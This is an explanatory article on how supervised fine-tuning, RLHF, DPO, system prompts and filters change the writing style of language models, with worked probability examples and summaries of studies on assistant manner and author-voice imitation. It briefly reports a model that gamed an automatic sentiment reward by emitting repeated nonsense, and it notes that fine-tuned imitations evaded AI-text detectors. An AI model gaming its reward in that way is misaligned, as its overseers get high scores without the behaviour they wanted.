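# Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as ways to shape the writing style of deployed language models

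## How training changes the probability of what a model writes

Large language models are programs that produce text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Their writing has a recognisable style, which includes the typical length of answers, the use of lists or paragraphs, recurring words and punctuation marks, and tone. The companies that deploy the models try to control this style, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train a model on example answers in the style they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

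Both methods follow a much longer first phase of training, which produces a *base model* trained only to predict text. All later training is called *post-training*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, generated George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention a governor, a senator, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, generated Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

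Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning make some answers more likely and others less likely, rather than writing a rule into the model. A habit such as overusing the word "delve" becomes more or less common along with the answers that contain it. How precisely a company can change a model's style therefore depends on how training changes these probabilities.

### Tokens, answers and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model takes in the user's message (the prompt) and whatever it has written so far, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

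The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If "Certainly" has probability 0.2 as the first token, and an exclamation mark then has probability 0.5, one answer in ten will open with "Certainly!". Any particular long answer is very unlikely. An answer of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.8, appears about once in $10^{29}$ samples, so a user who asks the same question twice almost never gets the same text. Both answers still come from the same *output distribution*, the probabilities that the model gives to every possible answer to a prompt.

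Developers can also adjust how the model draws each token. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the usual adjustment, called temperature, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With $t = 0.5$, three tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, which brings in unusual words but also nonsense. At 1.4, one of the paper's models wrote a story about a doctor that turned into fragments of computer code. Temperature also controls style only crudely, because it acts on every token and cannot target a particular punctuation mark.

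### Style as a rate

A *style feature* is any property of text that someone can count or grade: em dashes per 1,000 words, the length of an answer, whether it contains "delve", how flattering it sounds on a scale of one to ten. Write $f(y)$ for the value of the feature in answer $y$. The model's rate for that feature is then the average over everything it might write,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, f(y),$$

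averaged again over the prompts that users send. One answer full of em dashes is weak evidence about this rate, much as one toss is weak evidence about a coin.

People who want to change a model's style may be aiming for a rule, a frequency or an overall voice. A *rule* requires a feature to appear always or never. For example, "Never use an em dash" requires the probabilities of all answers that contain one to add up to exactly zero. A *frequency* sets a rate in between, such as using em dashes about as often as human writers do, and can only be judged by the average across many answers. A *voice* (warm, dry, in the manner of a certain novelist) combines many features, so no single count can measure it, and readers recognise it more easily than they can specify it. Training suits a voice best because examples and ratings can convey qualities that nobody has managed to define, whereas rules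 and frequencies are hard to reach exactly.

### What supervised fine-tuning does

SFT starts from a collection $D$ of prompts with chosen answers. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities (written $\theta$), so as to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right].$$

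At each position, the program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the example. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 1 adds nothing. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probabilities of the example's tokens. Since the probabilities at each position add up to one, those of the other tokens fall by the same total amount. The base model was trained with the same loss. The main difference, as Lambert explains, is in the data and the masking of the prompt, so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

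There is another way to read the same loss, which makes it easier to compare with reinforcement learning. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. Let $P$ be the distribution of the example answers and $Q$ the model. Then

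$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The first term depends only on the examples, so training does not change it. The second term, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from the example data to the model.

In the ideal case, SFT reproduces how often each phrase appears in the example answers, including frequencies that nobody chose. If 30% of the example answers to one kind of question open with "Certainly", the loss is lowest when the model opens 30% of its own answers to such questions that way. SFT also cannot mark an answer as bad. A phrase that never occurs in the examples loses probability only because other phrases gain it.

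The bigger practical problem is that somebody must write or select the examples. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that tone and politeness are hard to capture in a single "correct" answer, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The second method builds on this observation.

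### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with pairs of answers to the same prompt. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The advice is nearly the same, so a rater who picks the gentler reply expresses a preference about style without having to describe it.

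To turn many such choices into a number that training can use, developers normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

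Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The *reward model* is a second network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to lower the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

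Raters judge each answer as a whole and give no reasons, so any feature that winning answers tend to share, including a feature of style, can raise the score even if no rater cared about it. The formula also treats all raters as one person, although Liu and colleagues note that raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of comparisons, but add that much of the disagreement is probably random noise.

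### The reward, the penalty and the tilted distribution

The training program repeatedly gives the language model a prompt, has it write several answers, and scores them with the reward model. It then adjusts the language model's weights to make answers with good scores more probable and answers with poor scores less probable. Proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm for this adjustment, limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. Lambert describes SFT as working on the next token, while RLHF works on the complete response and can also push the model away from things it should avoid.

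Maximizing the score alone goes wrong because the reward model only approximates what people like. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave an early demonstration by training a model to continue stories with positive sentiment, using an automatic sentiment score in place of human raters. Without any restraint, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and its average score was still around +8.0.

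The standard restraint is a *KL penalty*. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the new model for moving away from it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point by increasing the penalty for moving away from it. When $\beta$ is small, the model can change a lot to gain reward.

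This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write out both parts as sums over answers (leaving out $x$ to save space) and collect them under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its total, and divide by it:

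$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the denominator with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Training cannot change $\beta \log Z$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ agree, so $\pi^*$ is the one best solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the proof in this form and calls $\pi^*$ the *tilted distribution*. It is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior belief about what text should look like, the reward is the evidence, and the tilted distribution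 is the updated belief.

Suppose a model has only three ways to open an answer: "Certainly!", "Great question." and going straight to the point, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The direct opening earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, tilting multiplies the probability of the direct opening by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.39$, which gives 0.739, and multiplies the other two by $e^0 = 1$, which leaves them unchanged. The three numbers now add up to 1.639, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.37 for "Certainly!", 0.18 for "Great question." and 0.45 for the direct opening.

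| Opening | Reward | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly!" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| "Great question." | 0 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |
| Straight to the point | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.9996 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the best solution still begins more than half its answers with openings that earn no reward, because moving further from the reference model would add more in penalty than it gained in reward. A model that always went straight to the point would collect the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be $\log 10 = 2.30$. Multiplied by $\beta$, that gives a penalty of 1.15 and a total score of −0.15. The unchanged reference model scores 0.10, and the best solution, the tilted distribution, scores 0.25.

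"Certainly!" was twice as likely as "Great question." before training and remains so afterwards in every column, allowing for rounding in the last. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) states the general result that the ideal solution keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with equal rewards. A reward that doesn't measure some habit therefore does nothing to correct it among answers that score the same.

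Every answer that was possible under the reference model stays possible, as Dymetman notes, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. This holds even if an opening is penalized directly. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of −1 for "Certainly!" and 0 for the other openings would multiply the probability of "Certainly!" by 0.135, leaving it at about 0.17 after rescaling.

The same arithmetic produces side effects. Suppose that 80% of the answers that go straight to the point also use bullet points, against 20% of the rest. Before training, 26% of all answers contain bullet points. After training at $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 47%, although the reward had nothing to do with bullet points. In general, as $1/\beta$ increases, the average of any feature $f$ moves at a speed equal to the covariance between $f$ and the reward,

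$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f, r),$$

so features that merely keep company with the rewarded one rise along with it.

### How strong the tilt is in practice

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and they work out what this does to a preference that raters do not fully share. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model sets the difference between the rewards at $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the tilted distribution gives

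$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds that raters prefer one answer over another to the tenth power. If two answers started out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer the first, the trained model will favor the first over the second by 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

Their example for word choice is a pair of synonyms. If raters were evenly split between the two, the model's usage would not change, but exactly even splits are rare. If 55 of 100 raters prefer one word, the model would use it 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and practically always at $\beta = 0.01$. A slight and possibly accidental preference can become a verbal tic, and many such preferences together narrow a model's answers to a few of the acceptable ones (mode collapse).

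These figures describe the ideal solution, and real training stops short of it. The theory also assumes a penalty that not all training uses. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used it as of 2026, while Dymetman cites recent work on mathematical reasoning that drops it as too conservative. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the formula still describes practice without the penalty, because training begins at the reference model and rarely runs to convergence, so the result tends to stay nearby. Their argument seems reasonable for predicting the direction of a change in style, but weaker for predicting its exact size.

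Reinforcement learning and SFT also put the two distributions in the KL divergence in opposite orders. SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the examples. This pushes the model to cover everything in them. Maximising $J$ minimises the divergence from the model to the tilted distribution, which grows when the model writes things that the target makes unlikely but grows little when the model leaves out things that the target allows. Lambert describes the first tendency as covering modes (clusters of likely answers) and the second as seeking them. Mode seeking may suit a company that wants one consistent voice, but it hinders variety of phrasing.

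Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution to express the reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This targets the same distribution without a separate reward model.

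Lambert shows how a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" before and after its DPO stage. Before DPO, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. Afterwards, it gave much the same information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and a bulleted list of applications, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO designed to control length.

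Commercial models go through more stages than this outline suggests. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, was trained with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 33,000. Tülu 3 used around a million examples for SFT and a million preference pairs, followed by a small round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were training separate specialist models, sometimes ten or more, and then teaching a single final model to reproduce the specialists' token probabilities. Each stage starts from the previous stage's output distribution, so a habit that enters early can survive later training that neither rewards nor penalizes it, just as "Certainly!" stayed twice as likely as "Great question" in the earlier example.

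### Prompts and filters

A company can also change what users read without any training by using a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the conversation. Lambert mentions its use "to patch behaviors" and gives the example of a chatbot instructed to answer in the style of a pirate. In the notation above, the instructions $s$ become part of what the model conditions on, so the software draws from $\pi(y \mid s, x)$ instead of $\pi(y \mid x)$. The weights stay the same. The change takes effect at once, applies only to conversations that include the instruction, and disappears when someone deletes it. Training costs more, takes longer and is harder to undo, but the resulting style appears in every conversation, including those where another developer has supplied their own system prompt. An instruction such as "Do not use em dashes" still only changes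 probabilities, and it makes em dashes rarer to the extent that earlier training has made the model responsive to such requests.

A filter works on the finished text. One kind edits the text, for instance by replacing each em dash with a comma. This removes every em dash, but some sentences will read badly because a comma cannot do everything a dash does. The other kind rejects any answer that breaks the rule and asks the model for a new one. Dymetman describes the resulting distribution, the *filtered model*, in which answers that break the rule have probability zero and the rest keep their original proportions. If the rule forbids "Certainly!" in the example above, the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

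Training with a reward for obeying the rule approaches this distribution as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, but at any positive $\beta$ the forbidden answers keep some probability. The filter produces the distribution exactly if its test makes no errors. A program can detect em dashes without error, but a test for flattery needs a judgement, usually from another model, and the filter lets through any flattery the judge misses. Rejection also takes computing time. If 60% of answers break the rule, the software has to generate an average of two and a half answers for each one it delivers, and that average doesn't fall over time because filtering doesn't change the model.

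## Supervised fine-tuning on an assistant's manner and on an author's voice

Researchers have tested how well supervised fine-tuning can teach a base model the general manner of a helpful assistant, and how well it can teach a model one writer's voice.

### A thousand examples of an assistant

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, at a time when some developers were using millions. They did no reinforcement learning. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce a helpful answer, but it can just as well produce a forum quarrel or a list of further questions.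 A small set of examples should therefore be enough to make the helpful answer more likely.

The researchers collected varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. From Stack Exchange they dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. They changed the usual wikiHow opening, "This article...", to "The following answer...". Their own answers often acknowledged the question before answering it.

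Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style, instead of unfiltered ones, raised its helpfulness grades by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more similar examples did little. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and adding 30 greatly improved its ability to hold one.

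GPT-4 still won more than half of its comparisons. A preference test also can't separate an answer's content from how pleasantly it reads. The comparisons show that 1,000 examples can produce a convincing assistant, but they are only indirect evidence that the examples taught nothing but style.

### Where a base model and an assistant differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant from Meta, answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position they gave the corresponding base model the question and the assistant's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

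The assistant's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The researchers call a position *shifted* if the assistant's token came lower than third in the base model's ranking. Across three pairs of models, two of which involved SFT but not RLHF, they found that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted.

Most of the shifted tokens reflected an assistant's manner. Some opened an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great" in "Great question"), some started a list ("Here are some", "1."), and some introduced a caution or refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). "Remember" often introduced a closing summary. The tokens that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked first the tokens for "Chihuahua" and for its weight and length. The models also differed less later in an answer. After the first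 few tokens, the assistant's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

A base model that receives a suitable opening can therefore often continue in the same manner. Lin and colleagues left the weights unchanged and placed three example answers and a system prompt before each question. On their own test set, base models with this prompt matched or beat versions trained with SFT or, in one case, with both SFT and RLHF.

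It is easy to read too much into these percentages, for two reasons. First, the base model is always given the text that the assistant has already written, so one changed token near the start can redirect everything after it but count as only one shifted position. Second, the method compares only the ranks of tokens, not their probabilities. Suppose that after a clause the base model gives a comma 60% and an em dash 5%, and the assistant gives them 50% and 15%. The comma ranks first in both models, so the position counts as unshifted, although the em dash has become three times as likely. The method is good at finding new habits, such as "Great question", but it can miss a large change in how often an existing habit appears.

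Later work has repeated the comparison for other kinds of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) trained models on reasoning problems built from programming contests, once with SFT on worked solutions and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the 2023 figures. After reinforcement learning, 95.1% were unshifted and 0.2% shifted. The tokens that moved under SFT included words from the phrasing of the training problems, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". Those that moved under reinforcement learning had more to do with calculation, such as "count" and "sum". *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that the base model already favoured. Even where the two models' probabilities differed markedly, the trained model's top token was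 among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can still change style. The reward in these experiments depended on whether an answer was correct, so the model was not rewarded for sounding different. Llama-2-7b-chat, however, had gone through RLHF, where the reward does respond to manner, and it picked up many stylistic tokens.

### How far the hypothesis holds

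The claim about style has held up better than the claim about ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of worked examples and classified their mistakes. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, whereas reasoning kept improving with more data. They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. The LIMA copy's chatty manner was enough to win the comparison even though its answers were usually wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the preference tests used to support LIMA's claims.

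*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the superficial part of what an assistant had learned. The model's answers became safe and free of abuse, but it still did worse than the full assistant on mathematics and truthfulness. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), however, fine-tuned models on answers alone, with the instructions removed. The models still followed instructions, so most of that ability must have come from earlier training.

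Part of the dispute comes from loose terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

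the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain training examples, a few new weights or a prompt, so the measure puts all three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis on one scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance, about the size of one photograph. Getting the best scores out of a base model usually took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. On this account the ability is largely present in the base model, as the hypothesis holds, but it can be very expensive to reach, as its critics found.

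Both sides agree that a manner takes very few examples to teach, and for a company that wants to set a style, this matters more than their disagreement about mathematics. It makes SFT cheap, but it also means that a few hundred examples that share an accidental habit may be enough to teach that habit.

### A novelist's voice

A single author's voice is harder to learn than an assistant's manner, which is fairly generic and similar to a lot of text the base model has already seen. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked models and people to imitate 50 well-known authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy. The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They received $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and had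 no time limit.

In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief as the writers: 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt. Each training example paired a request to write about that content in the author's voice with the original excerpt. The researchers excluded from the training data the original passages on which they based the test.

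The 28 MFA writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose either the better written passage or, when also shown a passage by the real author, the one closer to that author's style. The MFA writers never rated their own work. Together the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

The paper reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. If readers choose the AI passage in 74% of pairs, those odds are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, so the odds ratio is about 8. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human passages. The table also gives the share of pairs that the AI passage wins at each odds ratio.

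| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA writers: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both fidelity and writing quality. General readers had no clear preference on fidelity when the models were only prompted, but strongly favoured the fine-tuned models. They already liked the prompted models' prose, and fine-tuning widened that preference. They also agreed with one another much less than the experts did. Anyone who had tested the prompted models only on general readers might have concluded that prompting was good enough.

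Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers attributed part of the change to clichés. Among expert readers, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between looking like AI and losing the comparison before fine-tuning, and a statistically insignificant 1.3% after it. GPT-4o had been through extensive post-training and had a recognisable style, which training on one author's books largely displaced.

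The fine-tuned model won more than half its comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. The amount of text per author made no visible difference. The median cost of training and generation was $81. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so there is little evidence about any single author. The prompted passages also came from three models and covered 50 authors, so training was not the only difference between the two conditions. The other differences alone are unlikely to explain a reversal this large, but they make the exact size of the effect uncertain.

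### Everyday writers and five samples

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) got much less favourable results with ordinary people's writing. They collected emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs by 400 authors, then gave each of six models five samples by one author and a summary of what to write. Authorship-verification software attributed about 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails to the real author, 50% to 66% of the forum posts, and only 17% to 21% of the blogs. Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly helped. GPTZero classified at most 17% of GPT-4o's imitations as human writing in any genre, and under 1% in three of the four.

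Even the high scores for news are weaker evidence about style than they seem. When the models were given no samples, their news articles still passed the same test more than 93% of the time. The software uses subject matter as well as style, and journalists tend to keep to their own subjects, so a summary of the content provides much of what the software uses to identify the author.

The two studies look contradictory largely because their main results concern different methods. Wang, Tripto and colleagues only prompted the models. They left out fine-tuning because most users can supply just a few samples and a separate model for each user would be expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that prompting failed with expert judges and detectors, even with 20 excerpts and a written description of the style. The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may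 imitate a style better when prompted.

The amount of text matters too. An author's complete works run to hundreds of thousands or millions of words, while the everyday writers supplied five short pieces. More text made no difference among the 30 novelists, but every one of them had written at least a book's worth, so this is weak evidence about someone with five emails. Famous authors also have an advantage because the models' earlier training probably included their books and discussions of them.

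The standard of success also differed, because imitations of novelists only had to beat another person's imitation, while imitations of everyday writers had to pass for the author's own work, which a skilled human imitator might also fail to do. Wang, Tripto and colleagues ran no large test with human readers, so it is hard to tell whether a blogger's friends would have noticed the failures the software recorded.

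Comparing prompting and fine-tuning on the same automatic measures helps to separate these explanations. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models imitate authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. When the content was not set, GPT-4 with a prompt had an average style score of 24 out of 100 across six classifiers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning on the authors' books scored 53. So the advantage of fine-tuning does not depend on human judges, and it was large enough for a small model to outscore a much bigger one.

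### Unwanted regularities

The same experiments show what else fine-tuning picks up. Wang, Lau and colleagues describe an author's text as a mixture. If $C_a(c)$ is how often author $a$ writes about content $c$, and $S_a(t \mid c)$ is how likely the author is to express that content as text $t$, then the books show only the combination,

$$T_a(t) = \sum_c C_a(c)\, S_a(t \mid c).$$

A company that wants the author's style wants $S_a$, but the SFT loss rewards the model for matching $T_a$, including the author's favourite subjects, names and plots. The problem became clear when the researchers asked for the author's style on a topic they chose themselves. The table's overlap column gives the BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words the new text shares with the author's books.

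| Method | Style score | Keeps to the requested content | Overlap with the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting GPT-4 | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

EDITORS, their own method, is meant to keep content out of the training signal. They first have a language model rewrite the books as plain statements without style, and train a small set of additional weights on those. They use these weights to identify which directions in the network's internal activity mostly carry content, then remove those directions while training a second set of weights on the original prose. The style score rose and copying fell, although the model still followed the requested content less faithfully than GPT-4 did. When they began the second stage from weights already trained on the original passages, the style score barely changed but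 the content score dropped from 68 to 39, because the extra training had mostly taught the model more of the books' content.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found little word-for-word overlap in their fine-tuned passages, and their training format may explain some of this. Each request already described the excerpt's content, so the model could predict the text without learning as much about the author's subjects. In terms of the formula, a model that receives $c$ in the prompt learns something closer to $S_a(t \mid c)$. But their GPT-4o models were also far larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the two papers measured overlap differently, so it is unclear how much the format contributed.

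Careful selection of examples is the other defence. LIMA, for example, took a fifth of its examples from wikiHow and changed the usual opening, which the model would otherwise probably have copied into its own how-to answers. Habits that nobody notices stay in the data, and examples written by another model contain that model's verbal habits as well as its answers.

### No way to mark an answer as bad

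The arithmetic of a single training step shows why SFT cannot single out one phrase for removal. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible token $k$ a score $z_k$. If the example contains token $y$, the loss pushes each score in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k = y] - \pi_k,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. Every other token goes down in proportion to the probability it already had. Take the three openings from the earlier example, with "Certainly!" at 60%, "Great question." at 30% and the direct opening at 10%, and treat each as one token. After one full step on an example that goes straight to the point, the probabilities become 41%, 28% and 31%. "Certainly!" has lost the most because it was the most common. A company that objected only to "Great question." would have moved it by just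 two points, and no choice of weight on this example would tell the model which of the two openings was the problem.

Leaving a phrase out of the examples is also a weak signal because a rare phrase may be missing by chance. Suppose good writers use a phrase in one answer out of a thousand. A random set of 1,000 good answers then has a 37% chance of not containing it. So its absence does little to show whether the company wants the phrase banned or merely rare.

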